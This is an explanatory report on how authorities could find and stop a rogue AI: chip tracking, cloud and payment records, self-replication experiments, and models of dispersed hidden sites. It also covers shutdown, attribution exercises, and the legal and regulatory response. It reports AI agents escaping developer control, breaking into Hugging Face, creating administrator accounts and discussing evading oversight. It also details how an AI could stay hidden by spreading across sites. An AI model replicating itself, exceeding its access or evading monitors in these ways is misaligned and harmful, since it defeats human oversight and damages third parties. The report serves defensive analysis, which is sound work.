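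Heat and electricity use also show only that computers are running. A site drawing 14 MW may be training a weather model, and a rogue AI renting space in a well-known data centre would not change how the building looked. Investigators would need some other reason to suspect a site, or access to its records.

### Chip sales and location checks

A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so investigators can often trace the chips from the factory. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify the owners of many others but still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A rogue AI with 10,000 chips would need only 1% of those. The count also leaves out gaming chips, which can run smaller models.

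Sales records identify a chip's first buyer but may not show where the chip went next. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators questioned him about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. In his written testimony, Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia was still investigating (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

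When people divert chips, prosecutors at least have someone to charge. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

A chip can also help establish its own location by replying to a signal from a trusted server at a known place. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

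The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require checks on the location of exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept inspections, companies' own certifications or these timed signals. A House committee approved a version in March 2026, and by July supporters expected it to become part of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Congress was still negotiating in mid-November. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December and noted that the committee's version would give the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also wants inspections to be random, because the bill says only that they must be "periodic".

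The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since partly confirmed this. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company announced it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies chips' identity and location for government audits.

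Location checks would make it harder to assemble a large hidden stock of new chips. They would do little about a rogue AI that rented or broke into chips at their approved address, because those chips would pass the check whatever they were running. The bill also would not make it possible to switch off a suspicious chip. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, notes that it may not be read as requiring a kill switch.

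### Cloud accounts and stolen computing time

A cloud company has each customer's name, payment details and a record of every machine the customer rents. Air and colleagues put the price of renting an H100 at about $2.50–4 an hour. Kimi K3 would need five standard servers with eight H100s each. Renting them would cost between $0.9 million and $1.4 million a year, and many customers spend that much. A customer renting 10,000 H100s would owe more than $200 million a year, and few companies would extend that much credit to someone they had never met.

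Investigators have used account and payment records to identify people before, as the FBI did with the North Korean programmer Park Jin Hyok. But a cloud company's identity check does not reveal that an account has been stolen, and there is little public evidence of how often these checks catch a customer using a false identity.

A rogue AI that could not pay for computing power might use other people's machines without permission, as criminals already do to mine cryptocurrency. *cryptoRAN* (2023) notes that victims may not notice immediately, but their electricity bills rise and their equipment wears out. The owner of a stolen cloud account is billed for the intruder's usage and has good reason to question the charge. Owners sometimes catch intruders, as the owner of the hijacked server in OALABS's case did.

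An AI copying itself onto a machine would leave further signs. In Air and colleagues' tests, the agents moved up to 119 GB of weights, started new software to run the model and put unusual loads on the accelerators. This activity would stand out in an ordinary office, but AI companies move large models between servers every day. It would therefore be easiest to overlook at those companies, which own many of the machines a rogue AI would want.

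### Following the payments

Cryptocurrency is easier to trace than many people think. Bitcoin records every payment in a public ledger, under addresses instead of names. Investigators begin with an address they can tie to a crime, such as one in a ransom note. They look for other addresses that the same owner seems to control, then follow the money to a business that knows who its customers are.

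*Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) applied the early steps to many criminal groups. For Netwalker, a group that locked victims' files and demanded payment, it expanded 66 known addresses to 329 and found payments worth about $28 million. Tracing can also help recover money, as in 2021, when the US Justice Department seized about $2.3 million in bitcoin that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline had paid to DarkSide, another such group.

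The method needs a known address to start from. The study had only three for DarkSide and found no others, so its $9.1 million total leaves out any victim whose payment address never became known. A payment trail may also stop at a service that keeps no useful customer records.

Human thieves usually want to spend their money on things like houses and cars, and they may have to give their names when they exchange it. An AI would have no use for most of these things, but it would still need computing power, and anyone who sold it hardware would need a delivery address.

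### What METR concluded in 2024

In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which considered whether AI agents could earn money, obtain hardware and multiply without human control. It found no obstacle that would certainly stop them.

METR considered business email compromise as a source of income for agents. In this fraud, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and persuades a company to send money. METR estimated that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. *Small models, big threats* (2026) puts the losses from such fraud at $2.9 billion in 2023, and 5% of that is $145 million, less than METR estimated. That would still be enough to rent between 8,000 and 16,000 older accelerators around the clock at Air and colleagues' prices. METR also identified gaming chips as hardware that agents could buy, and estimated that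 these chips made up about a tenth of the computing power available for running models.

METR also judged that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down a network of clusters if the agents were good at hiding them. Its researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. Rogue agents might survive for years and still have far less hardware than the companies and governments opposing them.

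Later evidence on income is less alarming. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of four attempts. Four short attempts by one model are weak evidence about what an agent could earn over a longer period, especially through fraud. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

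### Models that copy themselves

By contrast, the evidence on copying has become more worrying. Air and colleagues gave agents a single instruction to break into a server, steal its login details and install a working model there. They counted an attempt as successful only if the new copy answered questions. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Successful attempts |
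|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights, while Qwen3.6-27B installed itself. In a further test, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies did the same to machines in Finland and then India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

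These experiments do not show that a model could spread this way across the real internet. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and stored its login details where an intruder could find them. The researchers also told the agents which server to attack. In reality, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with suitable accelerators, and few internet-connected machines have these. Air and colleagues consider this the main obstacle.

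The agents were also following instructions. According to Air and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models' self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a Mandiant figure that Air and colleagues cite. If suitable targets were plentiful, the AI might move many times before the first victim noticed the intrusion.

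### A rogue AI inside its developer

Investigators have the best chance of locating a rogue AI while it is still on its developer's machines. METR studied this case in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The report covers "rogue deployments", METR's term for groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission.

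According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and a motive to start a very small rogue deployment. The motive could simply be wanting more computing power to finish a task. But the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

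A METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. He found gaps through which a model could have run roughly one unmonitored copy of itself. He thought the company would discover it within days, or at most weeks, because any ambitious plan takes many actions. 80,000 Hours explains that the model would have to avoid suspicion in the cloud logs, the bills and the network records, and that all these records would have to agree with one another if someone investigated. Anthropic's best internal models were poor at this kind of planning. When METR showed them 32 strategies for evading monitoring, half of them effective, they could hardly tell the effective ones from the rest.

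The events of July 2026 were a harder test than METR's because they were real. OpenAI took 12 days after its agents reached the internet to connect them with the Hugging Face break-in. The delay is compatible with METR's conclusion because that concerned a company that was actively investigating. OpenAI had the necessary records but was not looking for escaped agents. It has since told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face (*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026).

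### A rogue AI using a provider's service

An agent can also run outside its developer's systems while relying on a provider for its model. The software that carries out its actions is small enough for almost any rented server, but every decision requires a request to the provider. Investigators therefore know roughly where the model is, because it runs in the provider's data centre, but they still need to find the account sending the requests, and canaries could help them do so.

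Such an agent depends on companies that can cut it off. If its operator has abandoned it, somebody or something must still pay for its requests. It could switch to another provider or use a stolen account, but each switch would create records at another company, and only a few companies provide the most capable models.

The agent could escape this dependence by moving to an open-weight model on hardware it controlled. That model would probably be less capable, since the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. As open-weight models improve, providers' records will become less useful for finding agents.

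### A rogue AI on scattered machines

If copies of a rogue AI run on private or hijacked machines, no single company has records of all of them. Investigators would have to combine what hardware sellers, landlords, electricity companies, banks and victims know, often in several countries.

An AI running on privately bought hardware would leave a purchase record and need people to install and repair the machines. Police can question those people or pay them to talk. An AI on a hijacked machine would not need helpers, but the machine's legitimate owner may notice a higher electricity bill or slower performance, or may simply reinstall the software.

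Investigators who found one site could examine the weights there to identify the model. They could also search the machine's logs and network traffic for signs of other copies.

### Can a rogue AI grow powerful and stay hidden?

A rogue AI tends to become easier to find as it grows. It needs more hardware to run more copies, and more customers or victims to pay for that hardware, any of whom may have a reason to complain. An AI that ran one copy on one private machine and did nothing noticeable might never be found, but it would also have little influence.

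A rogue AI might avoid detection by spreading its hardware across many sites. The 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example could occupy 250 sites, with 40 at each. Each site could run Kimi K3 and would draw about 56 kW, too little to attract the attention of a satellite analyst or an electricity company.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody has a 2% chance of discovering any given site in a year, and that the sites are independent. The chance that all 250 remain hidden is:

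0.98²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

Investigators would almost certainly learn that the network existed, but they would find only about five of its sites in a year, and the AI could replace those. Spreading out therefore helps the AI survive much more than it helps it stay hidden.

This assumes that finding one site does not help investigators find another. If each discovery leads, on average, to r more, where r is less than 1, the five original discoveries become:

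5 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.5, investigators find about ten sites, and with r at 0.9, about 50. If r reaches 1, they may keep finding new sites until they have found most of the network. The value of r depends on what the sites have in common, such as a seller, a bank account or regular messages to one another.

The AI could lower r by keeping its sites apart, but then they could not easily share money or work together on anything large. Training a stronger model, for example, requires chips to exchange a great deal of data. Koopmanschap and Barten note that newer training methods need less communication, so separation is becoming less of an obstacle. More sites also mean more deliveries and more people who could report something. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could work even against AI development split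 among fairly small clusters.

Spreading out therefore helps a rogue AI grow while staying hidden, although growth still makes it easier to find. A few hundred small sites might be very hard to eliminate, which supports METR's 2024 judgement. But 10,000 accelerators are only 0.05% of the chips in Epoch AI's count, and an AI that wanted to rival a large company would need many times more.

However, the amount of hardware an AI uses is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. A few capable agents can break into a company, and they need less and less hardware to do it. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 on a test by Air and colleagues while running on a single accelerator that any cloud customer could rent.

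## What can the authorities do once they know what or who is responsible?

Police often know a hacker's name but still cannot make an arrest. They can sometimes seize the hacker's servers or money instead, and they could also seize the servers or money a rogue AI uses. But there is no close equivalent to arresting a model, because other copies may be running elsewhere.

### How often hackers are caught

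Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, in *To Catch a Hacker*, estimated that American authorities made between 871 and 927 arrests for computer crime in 2016. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 298,728 complaints that year, so there were about three arrests for every 1,000 complaints. If only one victim in six reports the crime, the rate falls to about one arrest for every 2,000 crimes.

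Both numbers in this fraction are weak. The complaints cover many kinds of online crime, and at most 193,700 described serious attempts to breach an account or computer system. Counting only those raises the rate to nearly 0.5%. The researchers had no 2016 figure for the FBI's own arrests, so they assumed it was close to the figures for earlier years. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found in 2025 that national crime statistics still had limited coverage of cybercrime.

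The rate is also not directly comparable with the 17.4% of property crimes that American police clear. Eoyang and colleagues counted people arrested rather than crimes solved, and one arrest can clear many crimes. If each arrested hacker had committed ten of the reported crimes, police would have solved about 3% of them, still far below the rate for property crime.

Foreign hackers who work for governments are especially hard to catch. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) found that since 2014 the United States had publicly charged 93 foreigners in 24 cases apparently linked to a foreign state, and that only 6% of them had been arrested. The Internet Governance Project's *Are Indictments in Absentia an Effective Deterrent for Cyber Attacks* (2019) counted 13 arrests, extraditions or convictions from 25 indictments of ordinary cybercriminals, but only two from 14 indictments of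 state-backed hackers.

Both counts are several years old and include only charges that prosecutors made public. Prosecutors keep some indictments secret in the hope that the suspect will travel somewhere police can arrest them, so the counts may understate the chance of an arrest.

Such arrests still seem rare. In 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen accused of stealing COVID-19 research for China's Ministry of State Security, and Italy extradited him to the United States in April 2026. According to FDD's *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026), the United States had previously convicted only one extradited Chinese intelligence officer on hacking charges. Xu's alleged accomplice, Zhang Yu, remains at large.

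### When the hacker is out of reach

Governments have other ways to act against hackers they cannot arrest. The Hacker News (2026) describes a collection of 418 law enforcement actions against cybercrime announced between 2021 and mid-2025. Arrests made up 29% of them, takedowns of criminal networks 17%, charges 14%, sanctions 7% and seizures 4%. Agencies choose which actions to announce, so these figures do not show how often a cybercrime leads to any of these actions.

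Sanctions freeze a person's assets and prohibit companies from doing business with them. When American prosecutors charged Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai with hacking in March 2025, the Treasury announced sanctions and the State Department offered rewards for information about them, as Fortune (2025) reported. The US Department of Justice announced a reward of up to $10 million in a related case against ten other people, all of whom were still at large.

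Seizing equipment can help victims even if police never catch the hacker. The US Department of Justice's *CCIPS Enforcement Actions to Combat Cybercrime* says that since 2021 the department and its partners have disrupted seven major kinds of ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. Investigators seized the gangs' servers and gave victims the keys to unlock their files, which saved them hundreds of millions of dollars in ransoms.

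Governments also name those they hold responsible. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) lists attacks from 2012 to 2025 that the United States has attributed to foreign adversaries. Hinck and Maurer point out that an indictment makes such an accusation more credible, because prosecutors must be ready to prove it in court. An indictment can also reveal a group's methods, which helps others defend themselves. Its effect on governments is less clear, since China continued to steal American trade secrets after several rounds of charges.

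Seizing a rogue AI's servers or money could hurt it as much as such seizures hurt a human gang. Sanctions could deter companies from selling it computing power, if the companies could recognise the customer. Naming the AI publicly could warn potential victims, but it might have no reputation or diplomatic relations to protect.

A new treaty could make it harder for human hackers to find a safe country. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and more than 60 countries, not including the United States, signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It remains open for signature until 31 December 2026 and takes effect 90 days after 40 countries ratify it. Few had ratified it by early 2026.

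Countries that join the convention must make hacking a crime and help one another obtain electronic evidence. If a country refuses to extradite someone because they are its citizen, it must refer the case to its own prosecutors. A government that ordered the hacking could still prevent a prosecution. Human rights groups fear that governments will use the convention to obtain data about their critics. For a rogue AI, the rules on evidence would matter more than those on extradition, because its copies might leave records in many countries.

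### Stopping software that can be copied

Police can stop a burglar by holding him in custody because there is only one of him. If they switch off one copy of an AI model, the other copies keep the same abilities and may continue the same work.

Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 copies and investigators delete 990 of them in a day. If the remaining ten can find enough machines to double their number daily, there will be 1,280 a week later:

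10 × 2⁷ = 1,280

At that rate of growth, investigators would have to delete more than half of the copies every day to make the total fall. These numbers are invented, and a shortage of suitable hardware might slow the copying considerably. But each new copy of a model is fully capable as soon as it starts, whereas a human gang that lost 99% of its members would have to recruit and train new ones.

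OpenAI's response in July 2026 shows how a shutdown can work in favourable conditions. On 20 July, the day it connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI blocked the test the agents had been taking. By 23 July it had reported shutting down every job that used that family of research models, and it had locked up the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and the models derived from it.

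On 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint (a version of a model's weights saved during training) from the same family. This checkpoint had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI owned the machines, had the records and needed nobody's permission, but it took nine days to find the last known version in use.

OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It did not report deleting the weights. Keeping them lets investigators rerun the model to study why it acted as it did, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but somebody could steal the weights or start the model again.

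Shutting down a model also does not undo what it has done. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in the package server. They used these to create new administrator credentials and take control of the server again. So OpenAI also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 folders they had used to exchange messages.

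If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have stopped its own copies but not anyone else's. Authorities could have asked websites to remove the file and providers to stop running the model. They could have used the file's hash to recognise exact copies, but even slight further training would have changed the hash. People who had already downloaded the model could have kept it on their own machines, and most would have broken no law.

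If someone had stolen the weights, police could have investigated the theft and perhaps arrested the thief. But an arrest would not have stopped a copy that was running by itself, and the thief might already have sold or hidden others. A company cannot disable a stolen model the way it can cancel a stolen password.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks, and the officials could put pressure on its developer. They lost that leverage when an equally capable open-weight model appeared. The exercises concerned misuse by criminals, not a rogue AI, and the published summary does not discuss how officials would attribute the attacks.

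### When officials do not know who attacked

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, that dealt directly with attribution. In each session, which lasted about two hours, 11 to 14 participants played senior officials advising the US president in a scenario called Robot Insurgency.

The scenario began when a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world, and had begun taking over factories.

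During the first part, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

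The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its urgent help. Participants therefore also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They wanted a way to shut down particular systems, but doubted that the government could do so or knew which systems to choose.

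A role-play like this can show what information officials would look for and where their plans conflict, but not how likely such an attack is, whether investigators could identify the attacker or whether any response would work. RAND's designers decided how far the AI had spread and told the participants who was responsible. The exercise therefore did not test what officials would do if investigators thought a rogue AI was the most likely culprit but were not sure.

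The participants were also a small and varied group. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Smith and colleagues do not say how many people favoured each response, but the responses conflict because of what each would require of China, regardless of how many people favoured it.

How certain officials need to be depends on the cost of each possible mistake. In a simple model, they should retaliate only if the probability that the suspect is guilty exceeds:

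cost of retaliating wrongly / (cost of retaliating wrongly + cost of holding back wrongly)

If retaliating against an innocent country would be nine times as bad as failing to retaliate against a guilty one, officials should be more than 90% sure of a country's guilt before retaliating. They need much less certainty to isolate a suspicious data centre for a day, because a mistake would do far less harm.

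### Countermeasures that do not require a location

If officials knew a rogue AI was responsible but could not find its machines, they might consider disabling every machine it could be using. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures that the United States might try at short notice without other countries' help, but only for use against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe.

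One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. A strong pulse from one weapon covers about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 weapons. The power grids people depend on might fail while data centres survived, because their buildings would shield the equipment. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate.

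Another option is to shut down the internet. The most practical method may be to attack the domain name system, which translates website names into IP addresses. The system relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also store the IP addresses it needed and bypass the system.

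Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the busiest ones could slow an AI's spread, but it would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services. People would still have to find the copies already running, and do so without using the internet.

These measures make up for missing information by affecting everyone. Vermeer notes that authorities who can identify specific targets would probably do better to cut power to a data centre or a region.

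The third measure is to release other AI software that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt down and delete its copies. This could be more selective, since the software would search for the AI itself. Vermeer considers it more promising but highly speculative. The hunting software might need so much independence to beat a capable opponent that people could lose control of it too.

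Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and plan a coordinated response in advance. Vermeer did not assess more local measures, so this conclusion does not apply to a rogue AI whose machines investigators have found. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI has fewer systems it can attack.

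### Who is liable if nobody intended the break-in?

Hacking laws generally punish people who meant to do something they were not allowed to do. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. Both laws cover some reckless damage, but only if the person knowingly did something unauthorised.

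No published evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intended their agents to break into outside companies. The agents cannot be defendants because the law does not treat software as a person. A criminal conviction for hacking therefore looks unlikely in these cases.

The intruder in OALABS's case would be much easier to convict, because he told Claude and Codex to attack companies. Another operator might tell an agent to make money, notice it stealing passwords and let it carry on. Prosecutors could then argue that the operator intended the later thefts, though they would have to prove what the operator knew.

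Victims can also sue for negligence, which does not require intent. They generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused them a loss. Hugging Face could point to OpenAI's warnings on 27 June and 5 July, after which OpenAI restarted its tests. OpenAI could reply that it had fixed the flaws it knew about and that the agents escaped through a different flaw.

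Proving a loss may be harder, since courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial harm. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit connected to the Hugging Face incident, so a court may have to consider some of these questions.

Some newer laws impose duties on AI developers whether or not anyone intended harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face intrusion met that test.

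The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers doubt the Act applies to the 2026 incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model that did most of the work at Hugging Face was never intended for release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI sold a version of it to customers.

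### The official investigations

American states acted first. In early August 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face break-in, including notes in which an agent discussed escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general issued OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold, 2026).

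California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the start of October. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena seeks more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Press reports at the time also described a growing investigation of OpenAI and other developers by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

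Subpoenas matter because the decisive evidence in these cases was in the companies' own records. Hugging Face could only ask OpenAI for information, but a state can ask a court to enforce its demand.

The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the incidents, Euronews reported on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office had decided that the documents the companies had provided voluntarily were not enough. By 6 December it was assessing their replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its annual sales.

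Authorities can use these investigations to punish a company and make it improve its safeguards. The investigations are much less useful for stopping copies of the AI that the company no longer controls.

No public body is known to be specifically responsible for finding and stopping a rogue AI. In the United States, the FBI investigates computer intrusions and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps organisations defend their networks. The EU's AI Office regulates developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models. Each could contribute, but tracking an AI across several countries would require them to work with police, cloud companies and foreign governments. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted a plan for identifying compromised systems and shutting them down, and thought the United States had not yet prepared one.
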